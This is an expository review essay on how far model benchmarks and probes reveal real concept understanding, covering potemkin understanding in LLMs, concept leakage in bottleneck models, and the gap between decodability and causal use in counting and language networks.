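Exams also rely on several tasks having a common basis. A student who can define a concept gets credit for being able to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference may fail for language models. Their argument runs as follows:

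1. A concept is a set of rules for telling valid examples and statements from invalid ones. An interpretation, f, is any way of sorting them, and f* is the correct way.
2. Nobody can check every possible case, so a test has to use a few.
3. A few cases are enough for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
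4. A good test therefore needs only a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding. Any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the keystone set must be f*.
5. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would.
6. A model can therefore answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name, and call each case that the model gets wrong a potemkin. Suppose people misunderstand *bird* in only two ways:

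| | Robin | Penguin | Bat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Human error: anything that flies | yes | no | yes | no |
| Human error: any animal | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A model's interpretation | yes | no | no | no |

A single question about the bat is a keystone set for people, because both human misunderstandings of the concept lead to the wrong answer. The model answers the question correctly but wrongly leaves out the penguin, so its apparent understanding of the concept is a potemkin.

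The argument is valid. It shows that a human exam is a sound test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. How often models misunderstand a concept in other ways is an empirical question.

### How often models fail to use what they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the main sign that a model understood a concept. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

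The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of wrong answers on concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test of incoherence, in which a model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged whether each was an example. It gives the percentage of judgements that contradicted what the model had set out to write.

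| | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

The paper doubles its classification and incoherence rates so that 1 means guessing. Its overall classification failure rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing are not doubled. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling inflates the numbers, but then halves the classification, generation and editing rates, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were.

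The incoherence test was meant to distinguish a consistent but wrong concept from conflicting ones. This matters because the formal definition gives each model a single interpretation, and a model that contradicts itself may not have one. The models that contradicted themselves least were not the best at using concepts. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with its own examples but failed more than half the editing tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often contradicted itself and had the lowest failure rates for generating and editing. A model can therefore be consistently wrong, or do well on each task separately while its answers conflict.

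In another test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly. They answered the new questions, rewrote the answers to include a subtle error, and graded both versions. About 31 per cent of the grades were not the expected ones. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on potemkins because every unexpected grade reveals a mistake, and some mistakes go unnoticed when the model repeats them in grading. But the mistake may not concern the concept, since a model might have failed to insert an error when asked to.

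### Whether these are failures of understanding

The study did not measure a human baseline. The LessWrong post points out that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, which challenges the premise that a correct definition shows that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by adding correct classifications to the keystone set. They found only a modest improvement in how often models then answered all ten further questions correctly. This standard is demanding, because someone who gets each question right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time. They also give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but these do not show how often people would fail the other items.

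*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) scores both the answer to a visual puzzle and the rule the solver gives for it. Its human comparison shows that even people's answers and explanations do not always match. When people solved a puzzle correctly, about 91 per cent of their classifiable rules were the intended ones, and most of the rest were wrong or worked for an unintended reason.

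Several of the potemkin tasks also require more than understanding the concept. In one game-theory task, a model had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). A model may understand Pareto optimality and still lose track of the numbers. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18 and 27 per cent, respectively, of those about psychological biases.

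Some items look ambiguous or wrongly scored. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page with sample items from the benchmark, includes one about the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has made. In it, a woman's husband will not eat a cake she baked, and the model must write a line of dialogue that would make it obvious the effect is absent. It is hard to say what a good answer would be. In another item, the model must change a game to make it symmetric, so that swapping the players makes no difference. DeepSeek-V3 clearly failed, returning the original payoffs unchanged. Gemini gave both players equal payoffs in every outcome, which is symmetric. Its answer is marked wrong, though a very similar one from GPT-4o is marked right. The page shows only the start of Gemini's answer, so the mistake may come later.

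The incoherence scores are also hard to interpret. Claude contradicted itself on 52 per cent of the game-theory examples, about as often as if it had guessed, although it failed only 22 per cent of the generation tasks in the same field. Some of the texts that models wrote contain labels identifying them as examples or non-examples. Scores near chance on such texts suggest a problem with the question format or the scoring. The labels could also help a model agree with itself, so the very low scores of some other models may understate their incoherence.

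These objections cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the general finding. Models that could define nearly every concept made many mistakes when using the concepts, and some of these, such as DeepSeek-V3's unchanged game, count as mistakes even without a doubtful scoring rule.

### Similar gaps in newer studies

All seven models are now old. A search found no reruns of the benchmark on models released in 2026, but newer studies have looked for similar gaps with other tasks.

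In mathematics, *CORE* (2025) reports that after models failed an exercise, they could usually still state the relevant concept correctly, as GPT-4o did with the rational root theorem. A model can fail an exercise for many reasons, so these failures do not show that it misunderstood the concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but did not reliably judge whether a definition was correct and sometimes rejected correct ones. Producing a good definition may therefore be weak evidence that a model could recognise a bad one.

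*SimpleToM* tests whether models can infer what someone knows or believes and then predict or judge that person's behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but answered only 27.5 per cent of the applied questions correctly. The gap between the two scores ranged from 21 to 71.9 percentage points across the models tested. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap. Some failures therefore seem to depend on how researchers ask the question, as Suresh and colleagues' results with step-by-step reasoning also suggest. But a prompt can supply an inference that the model could not make on its own, so better scores with help do not prove that the model already had the ability.

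*The Grounding Gap* (2026) most closely repeats the comparison between feature listing and ratings. When 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts, they mentioned internal states less often than people do and abstract properties more often. Their lists correlated poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models did no better. In a rating task, however, the models showed a reasonable grasp of the same categories of property. The study also found sparse autoencoder latents selective for these categories in two Gemma 3 models. These latents are evidence that the models represent distinctions missing from their lists, but they don't show that the models use those distinctions.

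Another approach is to take a model's vectors and test how many human tasks they can account for. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of features such as size. The vectors matched human categories more clearly than static word embeddings did. One set of vectors can therefore contain information relevant to several tasks, but the model could still give incoherent answers if it used that information in only some of them.

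## Concept bottleneck models and hidden information in concept scores

A concept bottleneck model is a network that scores a fixed list of concepts chosen by people, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Nothing in the design of a model like Llama 3 forces it to answer from the concept information in its vectors. The current form of the bottleneck design comes from a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues. These models are often tested on CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species with annotated attributes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found CUB in 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed.

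For a photograph x, the model works in two steps:

1. A large network, the concept encoder, turns the photograph into concept scores, ĉ = g(x). It might give "hooked beak" a score of 0.95.
2. A smaller network, the head, turns the scores into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ), such as the species.

Researchers often train both parts together by minimising

λL_c + L_y

where L_c is large when the scores disagree with people's annotations, L_y is large when the label is wrong, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

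All the information reaches the label through the concept scores, so accurate scores seemed to fully explain the decision. If the head is linear, its weights show how much each concept contributed. If the model misses a hooked beak, an expert can correct it by setting that score to 1, and the head will compute a new label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that this reasoning assumes the model has learned the annotated concepts properly. Accurate scores don't establish this, because a score can be on the right side of a threshold and still carry information about something else.

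### How a correct score can give away the label

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have wings. A model scores "wings" at 0.6 for every bird of species A and 0.9 for every bird of species B. Any score above 0.5 counts as "present", so the model's concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The head can always identify the species by answering "A" for scores below 0.75 and "B" for scores above it. Someone who reads the explanation will see that the model based its decision on wings, which both species have.

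This is leakage, and an intervention reveals it. If an expert sets the score to 1 for every bird to confirm that it has wings, the head predicts "B" every time, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Joint training favours this arrangement because it lowers the total loss. With λ = 1 and the usual cross-entropy losses, the scores 0.6 and 0.9 give an average concept loss of about 0.31, and a head that separates them sharply adds almost nothing. If both scores were 1, the concept loss would be zero, but the head could do no better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.69. A larger λ pushes both scores towards 1, but a sensitive enough head can distinguish the species just as well from scores of 0.98 and 0.99.

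Parisini and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. If the model's score for tumour grade also carries information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

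### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two measures, both built from mutual information (I) and entropy (H). Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the label, compared with the true concept:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

Here c_i is the annotation for concept i and ĉ_i is the model's score. In the example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Having wings carries no information about the species, while the score determines it, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

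Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Suppose hooked beaks and webbed feet each occur in half of all birds, independently. A model scores "hooked beak" as 0.9 when the beak is hooked and 0.1 when it isn't. It scores "webbed feet" as 0.7 when they are present and 0.1 when they are absent, but raises those scores to 0.9 and 0.3 if the beak is hooked. Both concepts are perfectly accurate at a threshold of 0.5. But the scores share 1 bit of information, and their entropies are 1 and 2 bits, so ICL is 1/√(1 × 2), or about 0.71. Averaging accuracy over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one figure for each measure for the whole model.

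To test these measures, the team found pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage. They then gave each head the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts. The last column below gives the shortfall in percentage points. "Soft" scores are probabilities, and "logit" scores can be any number.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
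|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| | logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 |
| Flat shapes | logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| | logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 3D shapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 |

The last pair is the clearest case. Neither model made errors on the concepts or the labels, but one depended so heavily on extra information in its concept scores that replacing them with the correct concepts made its answers much worse. CTL and ICL detected the difference in all three pairs.

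CTL and ICL detect the extra information, but only the shortfall shows that the head uses it. The two kinds of evidence usually agree, but not closely enough to be interchangeable. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on the study's medical data, photographs of skin lesions.

The formulas have some blind spots. Averaging can hide a bad concept, because if one of CUB's 112 commonly used attributes leaked completely and the others not at all, the average CTL would be below 0.01. (The measure can also be reported for each concept separately.) CTL also looks at one score at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores carries. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by measuring all the scores together:

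I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. It is 1 bit for the two species. The estimate uses two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the concepts and scores together. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction. Some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the result depends on good classifiers.

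None of these measures can separate leakage from well-calibrated uncertainty. If one species usually stands in water, a well-calibrated score for webbed feet will be lower for that species because its feet are harder to see. The score then carries information about the species, which the formulas count as leakage. The measures also rely on correct annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy and missing annotations among the faults of CUB, and a score that is correct where the annotation is wrong can be mistaken for leakage.

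A model can also have low leakage but poor concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared models trained on expert annotations with models trained on concept labels from vision-language systems such as CLIP. They ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the task label. For each number ℓ, they trained one simple classifier on the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts and another on the true values of those concepts. They then subtracted the second classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, from the first's. Their leakage score averages the positive differences and rescales the result to a maximum of 1.

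On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, the model with expert annotations scored 0.41 and the others scored between 0.42 and 0.99. On CUB, the order reversed. The model with expert annotations scored 0.10, while a model trained on CLIP's similarity scores got only 0.01 and predicted species about as well. But the CLIP-based model's concept scores hardly corresponded to the named concepts. On a scale where 1 means that each concept score relates to a single concept, it got 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the model with expert annotations. A score labeled "hooked beak" that has little to do with hooked beaks is no use as an explanation, even if it adds nothing to what the true concepts reveal about the species.

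### Concept embedding models and the concept alignment score

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything else the label depends on. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) proposed concept embedding models to improve accuracy by giving each concept a vector. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and from these a probability ĉ. The head receives the mixture

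ĉ·ĉ⁺ + (1 − ĉ)·ĉ⁻

An expert intervenes by setting the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

The vectors make leakage much harder to remove. Suppose the "wings present" vector is (5, 0) for species A and (5, 1) for species B, and the probability is exactly 1 for both. The probability carries no hidden information, but the second number in the vector still identifies the species. Confirming that the bird has wings changes nothing, because the head still receives the same vector.

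Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. Label accuracy was higher in models whose vectors carried more information about the label, but it had no such relation to concept accuracy. The paper also cites a finding that removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts from CUB left label accuracy almost unchanged, which would be surprising if the head relied on what the concepts mean. Stronger concept supervision usually reduces leakage in ordinary bottleneck models, but in concept embedding models it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others.

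Interventions are a poor test of leakage in these models, which can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. Training includes random interventions that replace a concept's predicted probability with its true value. A network can adapt by putting more information about the label into whichever vector an intervention would select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of their five datasets.

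Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also proposed a concept alignment score, which extends the idea of concept accuracy to vectors. It divides a concept's vectors into clusters and measures how pure the clusters are:

h = 1 − H(c_i | Π_i)/H(c_i)

where Π_i records which cluster each item falls into. If every cluster contains only items with the concept or only items without it, h is 1. The final score averages h over all the concepts and over different numbers of clusters.

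The score detects vectors that mix up items with and without the concept, but not leakage. If the example also included lizards, with a "wings" vector of (0, 0), two clusters would separate the birds from the lizards, and three would also separate the two species of bird. All of these clusters would be pure, so the score would be perfect even though the vectors encode the species. Splitting a category in this way would lower the adjusted mutual information that Shani and colleagues used for word vectors, but it does not lower purity. Despite its name, the score tests only one part of concept alignment: whether a model's vectors separate the cases that fall under a concept from those that do not.

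### Alignment as the transfer of names

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a stricter definition and explains it with a game. A person turns knobs that each control one property of a picture, such as colour or size, and watches the numbers in the machine's representation. If they can work out which number goes with which knob, they can give the number the knob's name.

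Formally, each machine variable M_j that is meant to be interpretable must have the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where G_π(j) is a single human concept, N_j is independent noise, and π says which concept belongs to which variable. Two conditions must hold:

- As long as that one concept stays fixed, M_j does not respond to changes in anything else.
- As the concept increases, M_j on average always rises or always falls.

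The "wings" score fails the first condition because it changes with the species while the wings stay the same. Concept accuracy does not reveal this, since it measures only whether the score is on the correct side of the threshold. The second condition rules out variables that are hard to interpret even though no other information has leaked into them. For example, if a variable depends only on size but takes the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 for sizes one to four, someone who sees it rise cannot tell whether the object grew or shrank.

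Marconato and colleagues prove that a representation that meets their definition of alignment has no leakage. In their example of leakage, an image model was trained to represent the shape and size of small figures that were always in the centre. When the figures were moved towards the corners, a classifier using the shape and size scores could predict the nearest corner with better than chance accuracy. The scores were therefore not aligned by this definition, even though the shape and size annotations were complete.

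The definition also extends to concepts that affect one another. Anyone who has the concept of temperature expects metal to change colour when heated. A machine's variables for temperature and colour might each match the human concept when someone heats real metal, even though the machine's model has no link between them. Changing its temperature variable directly would then leave its colour variable unchanged. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment does not guarantee a successful transfer of names if the human and machine causal models differ greatly.

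They give more ordinary reasons why full alignment does not guarantee understanding. A person may be inattentive, confused, or overloaded with information, and an explanation's presentation matters about as much as its content. Alignment is also relative to a particular person. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient, so annotations from a general dataset may not match the concepts of the person who needs the explanation. Full alignment is also not strictly necessary. People communicate well with slightly different concepts, and a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones needs to share its users' concept of red but perhaps not their concept of blue.

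The account specifies precisely what concept accuracy leaves out, but it is hard to apply because its first condition concerns what happens when one property changes and the rest do not. Researchers can change one property at a time in computer-generated shapes, but rarely in photographs of birds. The paper is also theoretical and includes no study of whether people understand aligned representations better.

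### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the head and to train the encoder and head separately. In the two-species example, both kinds of bird would get a 1 for wings, so the head could not use that score to distinguish them. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that binary scores can also leak, though less. Both can be right, because the encoder's errors also carry information. If it misses hooked beaks in only one species, the zeros help to identify that species. A head can learn this pattern if it is trained on the encoder's predictions, but not if it is trained separately on the true annotations.

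Another remedy is to penalise extra information in the scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training makes each score sufficient to predict its concept but does not keep other information out. For a binary concept, the paper's method sets a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It penalises the squared distance between the score and its target, so the wing scores of all winged birds move towards the same value. It also adds random noise to the scores, which makes it harder for the head to exploit small differences, such as that between 0.98 and 0.99.

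They compared several designs on tasks where the listed concepts were not enough to determine the label. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of uncertainty about unlisted properties that the model's representation removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. The second is label accuracy in percent.

| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100 | 45.5 / 100 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
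| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 / 100 | 15.8 / 100 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Bottleneck with binary scores | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

(The binary design converts its scores to zeros and ones only after the point where the researchers measured the information, which is why its first figures stay high.)

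The first two columns come from artificial images labelled by an object's shape. A head that received only binary concepts predicted the shape correctly 24 to 30 per cent of the time, while the ordinary bottleneck model was almost always right. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy must therefore have come from information that its concepts do not cover, although all the models predicted the concepts perfectly on these images.

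With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, uncertainty about the unlisted properties fell by only 2.5 per cent, yet label accuracy was still 100 per cent, far above what the concepts alone allowed. The unlisted properties in this test were the colours of the floor and wall, so the measure could miss information about the shape itself.

On photographs, the remedies reduced accuracy much less, and the penalty also removed less information. The strong penalty lowered label accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CUB, but it barely reduced the hidden information on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy changed by at most half a point on either dataset. Models with the weaker penalties did better when people corrected some of the concepts, whereas correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model sometimes increased its errors.

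Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower label accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the listed concepts. That is reasonable if people need to check or correct the model's decisions, but those who only need the right species would lose accuracy in exchange for an explanation they won't use.

Better concepts can avoid part of this trade-off. When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts a task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the head was linear but the label depended nonlinearly on the concepts. A linear head, which people often choose because they can read its weights, can therefore make the concept scores harder to interpret. Raising λ reduced leakage only up to a point, and very high values sometimes stopped the model from learning the task.

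Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If even a complex head does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and a bottleneck model must either leak or lose accuracy. Adding unlabelled concepts can supply the missing information, but the head may then rely mostly on those instead of the concepts that people can read. They conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model if no better annotations are available.

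## Counting in vision models: information present and information used

A concept bottleneck model has to compute its answer from its concept scores. Most networks have no such restriction, so a probe may read a concept from activations that have no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found examples of this in a network that counts objects. They also found activations that strongly affected the answer even though probes could read little from them.

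### A network that counts squares and rectangles

The network is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. Over 12 layers, a process called attention lets each token take in information from the others. An extra token, CLS, collects information about the whole picture, and the network computes its answer from this token.

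Huang and Chang trained the network on pictures of one to ten black objects. Each object was a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. By the end of training, the network counted correctly in every test picture.

They trained linear probes on single tokens to find out where the count was readable. A patch with a black square looks the same whether the picture has two objects or ten, so a probe can read the count from that patch's token only if attention has brought in information from elsewhere.

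To find where in the network the count affected the answer, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Their main example used a picture of a square and a rectangle and the same picture without the rectangle. The network answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They ran the network on one picture, replaced a token at some layer with the corresponding token from the other run, and let the network finish. If the answer changed to match the other picture, the token affected the answer.

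In the early layers, copying in the missing rectangle changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. The surprising results came from the square, which is in the same place in both pictures, and from CLS.

| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the count from an object's token? | poorly | yes, over 90% accuracy |
| Does replacing the square's token change the answer? | yes | no |
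| Can a probe read the count from CLS? | yes, over 90% accuracy | yes |
| Does replacing CLS change the answer? | no | yes |

Part of this pattern follows from the network's design. The network computes its answer from CLS alone, so the object tokens that come out of the last layer cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain. Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation for the rest. In the middle layers, attention is still passing information from the object tokens to CLS, a transfer that is over by the final layers. Replacing an object token in the middle layers therefore changes what CLS receives, while replacing CLS there has little effect because later layers go on updating it.

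The finding about middle-layer object tokens needs qualification because the probe's task was harder than the intervention's. The probe had to pick the exact count out of ten, whereas the replacement only had to turn 1 into 2. In another example, the researchers copied the rectangle's token from a picture of three objects into a run where the rectangle was alone. The answer rose to 2 but never to 3, so the token seems to carry less than a full count, perhaps that other objects are present. The probes also had only about 750 training examples, each a list of 768 numbers. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so it may miss a faint signal. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern for 20 pairs of pictures, but all in one trained network.

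Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, found a similar handover in a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about pictures. They patched its activations using 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots. Before layer 15, the image tokens largely determined the answer. Their influence then fell sharply and the last token of the prompt took over, with its effect peaking at layer 23. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a related mismatch in Chameleon-7B, where a probe could tell spatial problems from logical ones throughout the first 16 layers, but intervening had its largest effect at one of them.

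Che and colleagues also found a resemblance to people, who are precise about small numbers and estimate larger ones. Qwen's activations formed separate clusters for one to four dots, while the clusters for larger numbers overlapped. The resemblance is limited, since the model miscounted about a quarter of the pictures even though none had more than ten dots.

### When the probe does the learning

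A high probe score can also mislead because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Robin" might always be 3 and "penguin" always 12. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

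selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

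Barez and colleagues still recommend this check in their 2026 survey, though low selectivity does not prove that a probe is bad. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore rewards pure memorisation in a way that the real task does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. This score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation begins by questioning the check's assumption that any success on random labels must come from the probe and not from the representation.

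Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks are also hard to extend beyond single words. A random count for each picture would be useless as a control, because nothing a probe learned from the training pictures would help with new ones. With ten possible counts, every probe would score about 10 per cent on new pictures, however well it memorised.

A better baseline for pictures is a probe on the input itself. Che and colleagues warn that for simple artificial pictures, a linear probe can count with over 99 per cent accuracy before the language model has processed anything. If all the dots are the same size, the number of black pixels is proportional to the number of dots, so a probe can count the dots by adding up pixels. Huang and Chang largely avoided this problem because each of their probes read a single patch. They compared object tokens with background tokens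 instead of using a control task, and found that in the final layers even tokens for blank patches carried the count.

Even a perfectly controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still be trained to decode the property from the models' representations.

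### Intervening on what a probe reads

Vision-language models often miscount, but the correct count may still be readable from their activations when they do. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes to read the true count from four such models and another to read the model's own answer. The true count generally became readable in earlier layers than the answer did, and the two sets of probes relied on largely different directions in the activations.

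They then steered each model by changing its activation h to

h + α · RMS(h) · (w_true − w_given) / ‖w_true − w_given‖

Here w_true and w_given are the probe's weights for the true count and for the model's original answer, α sets the strength of the change, and RMS(h) scales it to the typical size of the activation's entries. This change improved counting on all four artificial datasets over a broad range of strengths, while changes in random directions made counting worse.

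The result shows that these directions can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the models normally use them, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction. A strong enough push towards "5" might produce "5" even if the model usually relied on something else.

Removing information from a network tests more directly whether the network normally uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close brackets in the right order. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". A probe estimated depth, which is the number of brackets still open, from the networks' activations, and its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.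 But blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on pairs of brackets that were far apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

Sharma and colleagues also disrupted the input and copied in activations from a normal run. Copying them in just after the crucial attention step fully restored the correct answer, but doing so before that step hardly helped. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the networks find the matching bracket through attention. The evidence that they ignore depth is weaker, because other interventions suggested that depth information helps direct attention. Removing it at one point may therefore have no effect even though the network uses it elsewhere.

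### Splitting a probe into sparse features

A probe's direction may combine some features that the model uses with others that it ignores. In September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told it to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true, and used a probe that could distinguish true statements from false ones. They then rewrote the probe's reading in terms of the latents of a sparse autoencoder:

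w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

In this formula, w is the probe's direction, f_i is how active latent i is, and d_i is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstructed activation.

The researchers ranked the latents by the size of w·d_i, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

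Taking more latents from each ranking gave larger shared sets. Removing a shared set of 16 latents changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing a shared set of 54 changed it on 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6 per cent, and removing random latents changed it on 1 per cent. The order was the same when the researchers chose the latents using half the statements and tested them on the other half, but the gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller (12.2 per cent and 8.5 per cent).

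The shared latents' advantage is unsurprising, since the researchers chose them partly for their expected effect on the answer. A further comparison, with 16 latents in each set, is more informative.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
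| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

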